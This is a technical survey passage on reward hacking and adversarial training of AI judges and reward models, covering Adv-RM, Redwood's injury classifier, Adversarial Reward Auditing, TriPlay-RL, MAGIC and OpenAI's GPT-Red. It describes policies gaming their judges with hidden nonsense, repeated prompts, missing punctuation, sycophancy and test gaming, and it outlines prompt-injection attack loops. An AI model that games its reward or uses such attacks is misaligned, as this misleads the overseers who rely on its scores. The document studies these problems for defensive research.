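A stronger judge can apply a rubric more faithfully, but it can't make up for what the rubric leaves out. When the panel used the rubric, it preferred the medical policy trained with gpt-oss-120b to the original model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same three judges preferred the original on 78.4%. Training had made the answers longer and less accurate, because about 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded answers for including something and very little penalised errors.

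### Whether the result carries over to harm

Liu and colleagues studied the general quality of answers, where a needless refusal is a bad answer. Developers usually want a model to refuse a dangerous request, so a policy would gain little from the same strategy there. A policy trained for safety would have to exploit other errors in the judge.

In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) looked for such errors in Jev, a commercial judge that estimates how likely a response is to be harmful. On one test set, Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 responses that people had labelled harmful, and never confidently flagged a harmless one. The researchers then trained policies to lower Jev's estimate and measured the remaining harm with a separate judge.

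By that measure, the amount of harm that Jev confidently passed fell in all 11 runs, but mostly more slowly than the harm it caught. For example, if harmful responses per thousand dropped from 100 to 20 and those that Jev missed dropped from 10 to 6, the policy would be safer, but Jev would miss 30% of its harmful responses instead of 10%. When Lee and colleagues rewarded a Llama policy with a safe-or-harmful verdict instead of a probability, the amount of missed harm rose in both runs.

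People found ten harmful responses in the trained policies' outputs that Jev had confidently passed. Other language model judges, including leading commercial ones, caught at most one of them. Ten cases are too few for a precise estimate, but they suggest that a stronger judge would still miss much of what Jev misses.

Even so, training Llama 3.1 8B against Jev, with an added reward for helpfulness, cut the attack success rate on HarmBench from 28.7% to at most 3.3%. These runs lasted 300 steps, though, and in Liu and colleagues' experiment the sharp rise in gold scores came only after 700 steps.

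### Older policies and a judge that never learned

It's unclear how far the result applies to today's larger policies. Deception can raise a small model's score more because its honest answers are worse. In Zhou's experiments, the gap between approval and accuracy shrank from 74 points to 9 when the policy reasoned normally and got 84% of its answers right. But larger models still fail at hard enough tasks, and Mahmoud and colleagues found that exploitation of their weak judge grew by about the same amount whether the policy had 7, 14 or 32 billion parameters.

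Newer judges resist crude tricks. When Lyu and colleagues tested a recent judge, Qwen3.8-27B, on their 14 tricks, it accepted one on 1.5% of problems, another on 0.4%, and the other 12 on none. But all 14 tricks were public before the test, while Liu and colleagues' policy found a new one by searching.

The gold scorer in that experiment also never trained on the answers that had fooled it. Repairing a judge each time someone finds an exploit can work, but sometimes the policy finds another exploit. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, reports that an agent in training overwhelmed the judge with increasingly complex code until the developers added a style check. When Lyu and colleagues blocked the trick their policy had been using, it began exploiting a different one 10 to 20 steps later.

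Continual retraining would let the judge respond to each new trick, but Wang and colleagues warn in their survey of reward hacking that the policy and the judge could still settle into a form of it that is harder to see.

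## Adv-RM: training a reward model until its attacker fails

Developers can also harden a scorer through adversarial training, which means attacking it, training it on whatever fooled it, and attacking again. They might stop when the next exploit would take an attacker more effort than it is worth, or when the attacker can't find one at all. In 2022, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, measured how much effort attacks took. In 2025, Nvidia's Adv-RM system stopped training when its attacker failed to find an exploit.

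### Minutes per successful attack

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, built a classifier to filter the output of a program that wrote fan fiction. The program read three sentences of a story and added a fourth, and the classifier had to block any sentence that introduced an injury to a character. The Redwood team chose injuries because people can recognise them without special training. They treated every missed injury as if it were a catastrophe.

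The classifier first learned from 166,210 labelled examples. The researchers then attacked it in three rounds:

1. Contractors wrote injuries that the classifier passed as harmless.
2. GPT-3 paraphrased these examples, and the researchers kept the paraphrases that still got through.
3. Contractors rewrote violent passages with a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the score and suggested replacements that lowered it.

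People labelled the examples from each round, and the researchers trained a new classifier on everything collected so far. They then timed how long contractors took to find a new failure.

| | Original classifier | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| With the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |

The 44-minute figure has a 95% interval of 31 to 67 minutes. An earlier version of *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* reported that the time without the tool had tripled, but the later version says it doubled. On ordinary story text, both classifiers missed 2 of 2,447 injuries.

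Times like these can support a decision to stop. If an attacker pays someone \$30 an hour, an exploit costs \$6.50 against the original classifier and \$13 against the final one, so the training deters only attackers who would gain between \$6.50 and \$13. Deterring an attacker who would gain \$35,000, the top reward in the jailbreak bounty described earlier, would require raising the average time to about 1,170 hours, which is more than eleven further doublings.

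Stopping once attacks take too much effort doesn't require a perfect scorer, but it does require knowing the attacker's easiest method. Redwood's contractors mostly found borderline cases, such as a sentence that only hinted at a death. One of the researchers used the same tool for about an hour and got the classifier to pass a sentence in which a character's heart exploded and he died instantly. After publication, finding a similar example took about 40 minutes. Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* says that the classifier wasn't robust and that the original announcement was too positive. It adds that much of the measured gain probably came from the classifier learning to recognise signs of the contractors' edits.

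Human labels were also less reliable on adversarial examples. Two labellers disagreed on 10.2% of them, compared with 0.4% of ordinary test examples. A third person settled the disagreements, but many of the cases were so ambiguous that a confident label would have been misleading.

### An attacker without an answer key

Redwood also tried to replace the contractors with a language model. Ziegler and colleagues point out that such an attacker can't be relied on to recognize descriptions of injuries better than the best classifier does. If it did, someone could extract that knowledge and use it as a better classifier, which would then need its own attacker.

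The researchers tried to get around this by training two classifiers on somewhat different data and rewarding the attacker when the two disagreed. Often the attacker had only found a harmless sentence that one classifier wrongly flagged. It also kept writing similar examples, and the researchers dropped the idea.

Adv-RM made a similar idea work. Its second scorer only has to be right about some of the outputs on which the first is badly wrong, which is much easier than being better than the first overall.

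### How Adv-RM finds and uses an exploit

In Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, the attacker is a small Llama model that learns by reinforcement learning to write bad responses with high scores. Call the reward model under attack $R_1$ and the second reward model $R_2$, with both sets of scores rescaled to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The threshold $T(x)$ is the average score that $R_1$ gives to ordinary responses to the prompt $x$. For a response $y$, the attacker receives

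$$R_{\text{adv}}(x,y) = \begin{cases} R_1(x,y) - \lambda R_2(x,y) & \text{if } R_1(x,y) > T(x) \\ R_1(x,y) - C & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The researchers tried 8, 10 and 12 for $\lambda$, so a low score from $R_2$ matters about ten times as much as a high score from $R_1$. $C$ is a penalty of 25 points. (The appendix prints it as −25, which would turn the penalty into a bonus.)

The next table uses invented scores, with $\lambda = 10$ and $T(x) = 0.2$.

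| Response | $R_1$ | $R_2$ | $R_1 - 10R_2$ | Attacker's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 1.5 | 1.4 | −12.5 | −12.5 |
| Slightly odd answer | 0.8 | −0.5 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| Long answer with nonsense in the middle | 1.2 | −2.0 | 21.2 | 21.2 |
| Pure nonsense | −1.0 | −3.0 | 29.0 | −26.0 |
| Flattering but false answer | 1.2 | 1.0 | −8.8 | −8.8 |

Without the threshold, the attacker's best choice would be pure nonsense, which fools nobody, rather than the long answer with hidden nonsense.

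A filter then discards weak examples, keeping a response only if $R_1$ scores it above the threshold and $R_1 - \lambda R_2$ is more than 1.96 standard deviations above its average for ordinary responses. If that average is 0 and the standard deviation is 9, the cut-off is 17.6. The filter keeps the hidden nonsense, at 21.2, and discards the slightly odd answer, at 5.8.

Each response that survives becomes the rejected half of a new preference pair. The preferred half is an ordinary response that $R_1$ scored above average, say at 0.5. The old reward model scores the rejected response 0.7 points higher than the preferred one, which gives a Bradley-Terry loss of 1.10. A model that ranked the pair correctly by the same margin would have a loss of 0.40. Bukharin and colleagues add about 1,000 such pairs to the original human preferences, train a new reward model from scratch, and attack the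 new model.

No person labels the new pairs, because the method assumes that a response is bad if the two reward models disagree about it strongly enough. The researchers tested this assumption in a simulation with a larger reward model as the gold scorer. Disagreement had almost no correlation with the gold score for ordinary responses (−0.05), but the correlation was −0.70 for the attacker's responses. This suggests that the penalties for disagreement that some ensembles use may mostly add noise until a policy has moved far from ordinary text.

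In the same simulation, the attack's success depended heavily on its details. On training prompts, 93% of the full system's attacks met a strict standard, which required the response to score above average with $R_1$ and near the bottom with the gold scorer. The success rate fell to 73% without the filter, 16% with equal weights on the two reward models, and 0% without the threshold.

### Who decides whether an attack worked

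Bukharin and colleagues then attacked three leading reward models. An attack succeeded if the reward model preferred the attacker's response to a second response but an outside judge preferred the second. The table shows success rates as judged by people and by two language models.

| Reward model under attack | People | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 99% | 99% |
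| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 76% | 82% |

The exploits were crude. The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt, the 70-billion-parameter model to long text with nonsense in the middle, and the largest model to responses without punctuation.

The 70-billion-parameter model was by far the most robust of the three by Llama 405B's judgments, but about as easy to fool as the largest one by human judgments. The measurement therefore has the same problem as the reward models, because someone has to decide which judge to believe.

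Part of the gap may come from the counting rule. A success counted only if a language model preferred the same response in both orders, so inconsistent judgments lowered the success rate. But under the same rule, the success rates for the other two reward models were 99% and 82%. Llama 405B may have had particular trouble with nonsense hidden in long text, perhaps because it shares weaknesses with a reward model from the same Llama family.

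The human judgments are more believable here because gibberish is easy to recognise. But four annotators assessed only 50 samples per method, and the standard errors for the two lower human figures are between 5 and 6 points. Chance could easily explain the difference between 83% and 79%, but not the difference between 83% and 24%.

The language models could also err in the other direction. For an older attack that replaces words with synonyms, the success rate against the Skywork model was 56% as judged by DeepSeek-R1, 20% as judged by people and 2% as judged by Llama 405B.

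### What the extra training bought

Bukharin and colleagues tested whether the hardened reward models were better to train against by using them to train Llama policies with 8 billion parameters. The policies kept improving for two to three times as many steps as with an ordinary reward model. The reward models' accuracy on RewardBench, a public test of reward models, rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%.

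In the simulation, the best score a policy reached during training improved only a little, so most of the benefit was that quality didn't collapse later. A developer who knew exactly when to stop ordinary training would have done nearly as well. But knowing when to stop takes a reliable outside scorer, and a hardened reward model is most useful to developers who don't have such a scorer.

The full procedure took 672 GPU hours, compared with 224 for ordinary training (32 for the reward model and 192 for the policy). Each adversarial round adds 192 hours to train the attacker and 32 to retrain the reward model, so two rounds triple the total.

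Policies did best with about 1,000 added adversarial pairs, and larger amounts made them worse. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the attacker's examples are too similar to one another, so the reward model overfits to them. If so, a developer can't make up for the lack of variety by running the attacker longer. Redwood had a related problem with contractors who found a simple trick and used it repeatedly. It concluded that it should have retrained the classifier much more often, so that old tricks would stop working and contractors would have to look for new ones.

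### What it means that the attacker failed

Bukharin and colleagues stopped after two rounds of adversarial training, when the attack no longer succeeded. This stopping rule is clear and needs no human labels, but it depends on how well the judge detects successful attacks. In the experiment on real preference data, the judge was DeepSeek-R1. With a judge that missed as many successful attacks as Llama 405B seems to have missed, training could have ended too early.

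Even with a perfect judge, the attacker's failure would mostly be evidence about that attacker. If it failed on all 128 prompts in a test set, its true success rate on similar prompts would probably be below 2.3%. That limit wouldn't apply to an attacker that writes different kinds of text.

In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) used an attacker that searched outside natural language against Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which ranked first on RewardBench 2. In two versions of the attack, 97.6% and 100% of the resulting gibberish scored higher than GPT-5's answers to the same prompts. Random text never did, so testing with random text would have made the reward model look safe.

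That reward model hadn't been trained with Adv-RM, so the result doesn't prove that one that had would fail too. A policy penalized for moving away from its starting point would also rarely write such text. The experiment is more relevant to deliberate attackers, who have no reason to stay close to ordinary language.

Errors that both reward models share are a more serious problem for policy training. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss bad responses if every reward model rates them highly. The formula makes this worse by penalising the attacker for finding them. In the invented example, both reward models rate the flattering but false answer highly, so the attacker earns −8.8 and learns to avoid it. A policy trained later receives only $R_1$'s score, which rewards such answers.

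The attacker could fail because the reward models have become more alike. If a developer retrained both on the same new pairs, they might start to agree on responses that are still bad. The attacker would then find less disagreement, but the reward model would be no safer against a policy.

In theory, the contest could end at a Nash equilibrium, as AdvGame's could. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) proves that one exists for a similar game about errors in mathematical reasoning, but explicitly does not claim to find it. That game also includes a program that uses reference solutions to decide whether a reasoning step is wrong.

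So stopping when the attacker fails is a practical choice. It is most reasonable when the attacker resembles the policy that will later train against the reward model, as in Adv-RM's experiments, where both start from the same Llama model and learn by the same method. But the attacker's failure is a weak reason to trust a scorer that strangers will attack.

### Adversarial Reward Auditing: looking inside the reward model

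A developer could look for shared errors without using another reward model. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses a small network called the Auditor to estimate, from the reward model's internal activations, the probability that a response got its score legitimately. The reward model stays fixed while an attacker called the Hacker learns to get high scores and keep that probability high.

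The Auditor needs examples of exploits to learn from. Beigi and colleagues find them by comparing each of the Hacker's responses with a pair that people have already ranked. They give it a suspicion score

$$S = (1 - C)\,G$$

where $G$ is how far its reward exceeds the preferred response's, as a multiple of the gap between the preferred and rejected responses. $C$ measures direction. It is close to 1 if the activations differ from the rejected response's in the same way that the preferred response's do, and close to 0 if they differ in an unrelated way.

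Suppose the rejected response scores 1, the preferred one 2 and the Hacker's 4, so that $G = 2$. With $C = 0.9$, the suspicion score is 0.2. With $C = 0.1$, it is 1.8, and the response looks like an exploit. A response that was much better in some new way could get a high suspicion score, so this rule can raise false alarms too.

During later policy training, the Auditor's probability $A$ reduces the reward $R$ to $R \cdot A^\gamma$, with $\gamma$ set to 2 or 3. In one test, the Auditor gave honest responses an average probability of 0.89 and exploits 0.21. At those probabilities and $\gamma = 2$, a reward of 10 would fall to 7.9 for an honest response and 0.4 for an exploit. Rewards must be positive, because shrinking a negative one towards zero would raise an exploit's reward, so a developer may have to rescale the scores first.

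Beigi and colleagues compared their system directly with Adv-RM. The next table gives their results for policies based on Llama 3.1 8B. Sycophancy means giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees, and code gaming means passing visible tests without solving the problem.

| Training | Sycophancy | Code gaming | Answer length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 34.1% | 3.8% | 142 |
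| Ordinary reward model | 67.6% | 56.9% | 341 |
| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 36.4% | 198 |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's outputs | 43.1% | 32.3% | 184 |
| Adversarial Reward Auditing | 36.4% | 18.4% | 157 |

The retrained reward model did slightly better than Adv-RM, which suggests that the Hacker found more useful exploits. Most of the remaining improvement came from using the Auditor during training. Beigi and colleagues attribute Adv-RM's weaker results to biases that its two reward models share because they learned from the same data. This is plausible for sycophancy, since people often prefer answers that agree with them, but Beigi and colleagues didn't test it by giving Adv-RM a second reward model with different training data.

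The Auditor's accuracy is less clear. Its area under the ROC curve, the measure used in the audit of safety judges, averaged 0.82 over the three problems. Its error rates for sycophancy are also reported, as 6.8% and 8.6%. Any detector with those error rates would have an area of at least 0.85, but the area reported for sycophancy is 0.82. The two sets of figures must therefore come from different responses, with the error rates probably measured on easier ones. An Auditor trained on sycophancy or length transferred poorly to code gaming, with an area between 0.55 and 0.58, which is close to guessing.

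Beigi and colleagues call a retrained reward model a one-time fix that a policy can eventually get around. But they freeze their own Auditor before the policy starts training. They argue that it will keep working because the Hacker tried harder to evade it than an ordinary policy would. This argument again depends on the strength of one attacker. TriPlay-RL instead keeps training its judge alongside the attacker and defender.

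The Auditor also inherits mistakes in the original preferences, which Beigi and colleagues list among the method's limits. If people preferred flattering answers when they ranked the pairs, flattery is part of the direction that counts as honest improvement. The chain of checks therefore ends with the original human rankings and a geometric rule for extending them to new responses.

### Text scorers and attacks outside the training set

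In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) study reward models together with models that rank search results. They define failure as a ranking error, which avoids the question of whether an output is harmful. In most of their attacks on reward models, they start with a response that people rejected and edit it until it scores higher than the preferred response.

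This reuses a human judgment instead of asking for a new one, but it assumes that editing a rejected response doesn't improve it. One example starts with a guide to building a generator of racial slurs. After 195 word changes, the guide ends with an instruction to make the generator "almost useless" and a statement that such content is illegal. The early steps are unchanged, so the reward model is still wrong to score the guide above a refusal, but part of the increase in its score may be justified.

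The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model against several attacks at once: simple typing and word-order changes, token swaps guided by the model's gradients, small changes to its numerical representation of the text, and inserted sentences. They then tested it with an attack left out of training, in which another language model suggests replacement words that fit the context.

| Attack | Success before | Success after | Average edits before | Average edits after |
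|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple typing and word changes | 93.3% | 62.7% | 98 | 276 |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 95.3% | 64.7% | 94 | 272 |
| Swaps that fit the context (not in training) | 99.3% | 97.0% | 49 | 83 |

The attack outside the training set still fooled the hardened model almost as often as before, although it needed about 70% more edits. Tamber and colleagues note that Adv-RM's evaluation of its hardened reward models didn't include standard attacks like these. A developer who had tested only with gradient-guided swaps would have seen a large improvement and missed the attack that still worked almost every time.

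The number of edits measures the attacker's effort here, as minutes did in Redwood's work. Each attack could make up to 512 rounds of edits and try 256 versions of the text per round, or about 131,000 in total. In a separate test on a search model, the researchers found that a smaller budget made adversarial training look much more effective than it was. An attacker's failure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much it searched. A larger reward model isn't necessarily safer. Among three sizes of Skywork reward model, the middle one, with 3 billion parameters, was generally the hardest to fool.

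Policies still benefited from the partial protection. With the heavier of two penalties for moving away from the starting model, Gemini 3 Flash preferred responses from a policy trained with the hardened reward model in 46% of comparisons, and responses from one trained with the ordinary reward model in 40%. With the lighter penalty, the gap was about 4 points. These gains are modest and could include outputs that both Gemini and the reward model overrate.

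## TriPlay-RL: training the judge together with attacker and defender

Adv-RM and Adversarial Reward Auditing both finish hardening the scorer before the final policy starts to learn from it, so the scorer stays fixed while that policy trains. Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TriPlay-RL*, argue that a fixed judge can't guide safety training reliably for long, because harmfulness depends so much on context. Their system trains an attacker, a defender and a judge in turn, but the judge's training labels come from other models that stay fixed.

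### Three phases and three rewards

All three models start as copies of the same Qwen3 model, which has 4, 8 or 14 billion parameters depending on the experiment. Tan and colleagues supply only 200 harmful requests from HarmBench and nine techniques for disguising them, which makes 1,800 starting prompts. Each iteration has three phases, and each phase trains only one of the models.

1. The attacker trains for 200 steps. It rewrites harmful requests and sends them to the defender and to models from other families. It earns more when the judge's verdicts show that an attack worked, and gets a bonus if a separate language model finds that the rewritten prompt keeps its original meaning and goal. It loses points for resembling its earlier successes.
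2. The defender trains for 50 steps on the attacker's newest prompts.
3. The judge trains for 50 steps on prompts and responses from the attacker's phase.

The judge sorts each response into one of three classes, and the defender earns −1 for an unsafe response, 0 for a bare refusal and 1 for safe help. This rewards the defender for helping safely instead of refusing everything, but it also makes the judge's mistakes matter more. If the judge accepts a harmful answer as safe help with probability $p$, and otherwise calls it unsafe, the answer earns $2p - 1$ on average, which is better than a refusal when $p$ is above one half. Safe help that the judge always recognises earns 1, so the danger is greatest on prompts where the defender can't find such an answer.

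### What the attacker and defender learned

The table gives attack success rates for the 14-billion-parameter models, after 16 iterations for the attacker and 10 for the defender.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker against DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 13.0% | 32.0% |
| Attacker against Qwen3-8B | 21.8% | 67.8% |
| Attacker against Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B | 60% | 90% |
| Defender on AIR-Bench 2024 | 13.9% | 4.4% |
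| Defender on JailbreakBench | 31.5% | 4.6% |

The defender's scores on four tests of reasoning, coding and instruction following all stayed within one point of the original model's.

Training the roles together also kept the attacks varied. When the researchers trained the attacker alone and dropped the penalty for repetition, the attacker's diversity score was 0.004, compared with 0.588 for the full system. That attacker succeeded 98.2% of the time against the weak Nemotron model but only 0.2% of the time against Llama 3.1 8B. The full system's attacker succeeded 85.4% of the time against Nemotron and 6.6% against Llama.

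### Where the judge's labels come from

The judge learns from a majority vote of expert models, which are not themselves trained in the loop. Several safety models first label each response safe or unsafe, and other models then assess its usefulness, which produces the three classes. The appendix includes prompts for Llama Guard 3 and a model called Octopus-SEval, which are probably among these experts.

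Write $e$ for the judge's verdict, $E$ for the experts' vote and $h$ for the correct verdict. Then

$$P(e \neq h) \le P(e \neq E) + P(E \neq h)$$

Training the judge shrinks the first term on the right, and repeating the training keeps that term small as the attacker and defender change. This is an advantage over a judge that copied the experts only once. But the training doesn't correct the second term. If most of the experts misjudge a response, the judge is rewarded for repeating their mistake. The experts therefore need checking too, and the paper doesn't report how accurate they are on the text that the loop produces.

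Tan and colleagues tested the judge on a separate set of 3,000 responses. To build it, they had Qwen3-8B write a harmful answer, a refusal and a safe, helpful answer to prompts from four benchmarks, and labelled each response with the type they had requested. A second system then labelled the responses again, and the researchers kept only those whose two labels matched. Experts did a final round of checks.

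| Judge size | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 48.2% | 56.2% |
| 8 billion | 54.9% | 64.3% |
| 14 billion | 97.0% | 98.2% |

The largest judge was nearly perfect before training, and afterward it judged 36 more responses correctly. The two smaller judges still got more than a third wrong after training. Yet defenders of all three sizes became safer, so accuracy on this set seems to be a poor guide to how useful a judge is in training.

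The set is also easier than the judge's real work. The instructions asked for refusals of at most 100 words and other answers of at least 600 characters, so many refusals can be identified by length alone. The filtering is a bigger problem. The paper calls its second labelling system "secure multi-party computation", which is normally the name of a cryptographic technique but here may refer to the expert vote. If so, the filtering removed every response that the experts mislabelled. If they had mislabelled 10% of the original responses, a judge that copied all their mistakes would still score 100% on the remaining 90%.

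### The claim of resistance to reward hacking

Tan and colleagues say that their judge strongly resists reward hacking. They could have tested this by repeating the training with a frozen judge and having people label responses from late in both runs. The claim would have good support if the frozen judge's scores had risen while the human verdicts got worse, and the trained judge's scores had stayed in line with the human verdicts. The paper includes no such comparison. Its closest experiment removes the defender's and the judge's training together, so it can't isolate what the judge's training contributed.

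GPT-5.2's verdicts on the attacker's final tests provide some indirect evidence, since nothing in the paper suggests that GPT-5.2 took part in training. An attacker that had only learned to trigger false positives in its own judge probably wouldn't have tripled its success rate according to GPT-5.2. Missed harm matters more for the defender, but the paper doesn't name the judge used in the defender's tests. GPT-5.2 could also share errors with the experts, much as GPT-4.1 accepted deceptive answers that policies had learned by training against other judges.

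The paper's ethics statement is more cautious. It acknowledges that the loop may amplify the judge's errors and calls the judge "an evolving approximation rather than a definitive authority on safety".

### Systems that keep the judge fixed

Self-RedTeam and MAGIC train the attacker and defender but not the judge. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) built Self-RedTeam around WildGuard, a classifier that labels whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful and whether the response is a refusal. In *MAGIC*, Wen, He and colleagues (2026) use separate models for the attacker and defender and take their rewards from Qwen3Guard.

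Both papers prove that the defender is safe at an equilibrium of the game. The proof for Self-RedTeam is short. Suppose some prompt drew a response with a score of −1. The attacker could send that prompt every time, so at equilibrium the defender's average score couldn't be above −1. But a defender that refused everything would average at least 0, so the defender would gain by switching, which can't happen at an equilibrium. Wen and colleagues strengthen the result to cover every individual response the defender might give, assuming each prompt has at least one response with a non-negative score.

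Like AdvGame's equilibrium argument, both theorems take the judge as given, since "safe" means only that the reward isn't negative. Neither guarantees that training reaches an equilibrium.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues give better evidence against reward hacking than the TriPlay-RL paper does. They trained one defender with WildGuard and another with Qwen3Guard, and scored both with WildGuard. The defender trained with Qwen3Guard did better on 8 of 11 safety measures, which would be surprising if the gains came from exploiting WildGuard. Attacks also succeeded less often after training when scored by separate judges. With GPT-4o as judge, the success rate of a multi-turn attack on the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 88% to 80%. They add that some benchmarks have predefined labels, but those labels describe the prompts, so a program still has to classify each response as a refusal or not.

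Results in the MAGIC paper give more reason for concern. Wen and colleagues tested the same 320 undisguised HarmBench requests in two evaluations with different judges. These are the attack success rates for defenders based on Qwen2.5-7B.

| Defender | Qwen3Guard | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 25.0% | 25.6% |
| Self-RedTeam | 4.7% | 19.4% |
| MAGIC | 1.9% | 13.4% |

Qwen3Guard and GPT-4o counted almost the same number of harmful responses from the original model, but for MAGIC, Qwen3Guard counted about 6 and GPT-4o about 43. MAGIC may have overfit to Qwen3Guard, but Self-RedTeam also shows a large gap, and its standard training judge was WildGuard. The two classifiers may miss the same harmful responses, or GPT-4o may have counted cautious partial answers as harmful. The evaluations also ran on different software. MAGIC is the safest of the three by both judges' counts, so some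 of the improvement is probably real. A person could find out how much by reading the 43 responses in an afternoon.

Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *DACE*, see a different weakness in these games. The attacker settles on a few strategies, and the defender forgets how to handle older ones. They note that TriPlay-RL's diversity penalty measures wording, so an attacker can satisfy it by rephrasing one strategy. DACE rewards coverage of 120 combinations of risk and attack style, and replays old attacks that still look dangerous. Apart from gradually discounting old results, it estimates an attack's threat as $(1+s)/(2+s+f)$ after $s$ successes and $f$ failures. Replays correct chance mistakes by the judge, Qwen3Guard, but an attack that it wrongly counts as a success every time keeps looking dangerous.

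### Refreshing the reward model with outside labels

Developers often refresh reward models in a similar way, by collecting new preferences on the latest policy's outputs and retraining. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested how far this helps, using a gold scorer with 7 billion parameters in place of people. In each of four rounds, the current policy answered 1,000 instructions twice, and the gold scorer picked the better answers. The researchers trained a small reward model on these choices, then trained the policy against it.

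The gap between the reward model and the gold scorer narrowed from round to round. In the first round, policies that moved far from their starting point got negative gold scores, but in later rounds, policies that moved just as far got positive ones. For most methods, the gains levelled off after about three rounds, and a little overoptimisation remained after the fourth with every method the researchers tried.

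It worked best to train each reward model on the preferences from all rounds so far and to restart the policy from its original checkpoint each round. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the previous policy, it couldn't recover from early overoptimisation, and its average gold score didn't rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds. TriPlay-RL carries its models forward from one iteration to the next, so a defender that learns to exploit the judge early might keep doing so after the judge improves. The two training methods differ enough that this is only a possibility.

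The refreshed reward models got their labels from a gold scorer that the policy couldn't change and that was correct by definition in the simulation. TriPlay-RL's experts are also fixed, but they aren't guaranteed to be right.

### When judge and policy share an error

The case for co-training is that a policy soon produces text unlike anything its judge was trained on. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) argues that fixed reward models make this worse, and updates the reward model on the current policy's responses. *Cooper* (2025) reports that updating a reward model during training countered reward hacking and worked better than keeping it fixed. But Cooper combines its reward model with precise rules, and the model compares answers with a reference answer, so the policy and reward model can't easily become wrong together.

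The opposing worry is clearest in training by majority vote, where the model is effectively its own judge. It answers a question several times, and each answer earns a reward if it matches the most common one. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a small model that learned to answer 0 to science questions regardless of their content. In one case it correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar, but gave 0 as its final answer. Every answer earned full reward because they all agreed. This outcome is stable because any single answer that differed from the others would earn nothing.

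*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves in general that a model trained with a majority-vote reward converges on whichever answer it favoured at the start, right or wrong. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such experiments, cites a run in which the share of correct rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within 260 steps while the reward kept rising. It also cites a case where updating the scorer delayed failure. A frozen scorer based on the model's own confidence failed near step 100, while one that changed with the policy lasted 150 steps.

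Shared judgment does not always lead to collapse, and *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) treats it as an open question when training without labels works. As with ensembles, much depends on whether the errors in a batch of rewards have a common component.

In their survey, Wang and colleagues conclude that co-evolution needs either outside preferences or real competition between policy and judge. They cite URPO, in which one model both answers and judges, as evidence that rewards a model generates entirely by itself often fail to produce a reliable judge. TriPlay-RL is safer because its defender can't change the experts' votes, so a total collapse like the one with the zeros is less likely. The remaining danger is that the judge learns to copy the experts' errors and the defender learns to exploit them.

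### When a stable outcome is also correct

Suppose the experts accept some harmful answers as safe help, such as working instructions presented as a list of things to avoid. The judge earns full reward for agreeing with them, and the defender earns 1 for giving such an answer. The attacker gets no reward for eliciting it, because the judge doesn't count it as unsafe. None of the three gains by changing its behavior, so training can settle on producing these harmful answers.

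False positives are less stable than false negatives because the attacker is rewarded for them, so they show up in the attack results. No model in the loop is rewarded for revealing a false negative.

A stable outcome is safe if, for every prompt, the responses the judge scores highest are harmless, because those are the ones a fully trained defender would give. The judge's mistakes about lower-scoring responses can slow training down without changing where it ends. *Peer Pressure* (2026), which trains attackers and defenders for code security, computes every reward with programs, so whether it meets this condition depends on what those programs check.

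With a language model as judge, people would have to check the top-scoring responses. If they read 300 of them, chosen at random from late in training, and found none harmful, the true rate of harmful responses among top scorers on similar prompts would probably be below 1%. Further training would make the sample out of date, since the next attacker might draw out responses that nobody had read. TriPlay-RL stops at the expert vote to avoid most of this labour, but doesn't show that the vote is accurate enough to replace it.

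## GPT-Red: checking attacks with programs where a program can decide

Self-RedTeam and MAGIC take their rewards from fixed classifiers, and TriPlay-RL trains its judge to copy other language models. OpenAI's GPT-Red (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) instead uses ordinary programs to score many of its tasks. GPT-Red is a model trained to attack other models, mainly by prompt injection, which means planting instructions in text that the defender will read. Its training started from GPT-5.5 and used roughly as much compute as the reinforcement learning for OpenAI's recent production models. OpenAI then used its attacks to train GPT-5.6.

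### The seven-step loop

GPT-Red trains against a varied group of defenders, which learn at the same time. Each iteration has seven steps:

1. The training system picks a conversation, a set of files and a defender.
2. It chooses where the attack will go, such as a web page or an email, and gives the attacker a goal, such as making the defender leak private data.
3. The attacker tries out drafts on the defender and submits one. The system discards the practice runs.
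4. The system checks whether the attack is valid. An invalid attack earns zero.
5. The system inserts the attack, and the defender carries on from that point.
6. Scorers specific to the task compute the rewards.
7. Both models learn from their rewards.

Step 4 exists because a simulated attacker could win by changing things that a real outsider can't. An outsider might control part of a web page, for example, but not the search tool that delivers it. GPT-Red may therefore edit only a single tool response or a few unprivileged files. If a valid attack that fails earns zero, as an invalid one does (Wallace and colleagues don't give the figure), an invalid attack scores no worse than a failed one, but training won't reinforce it.

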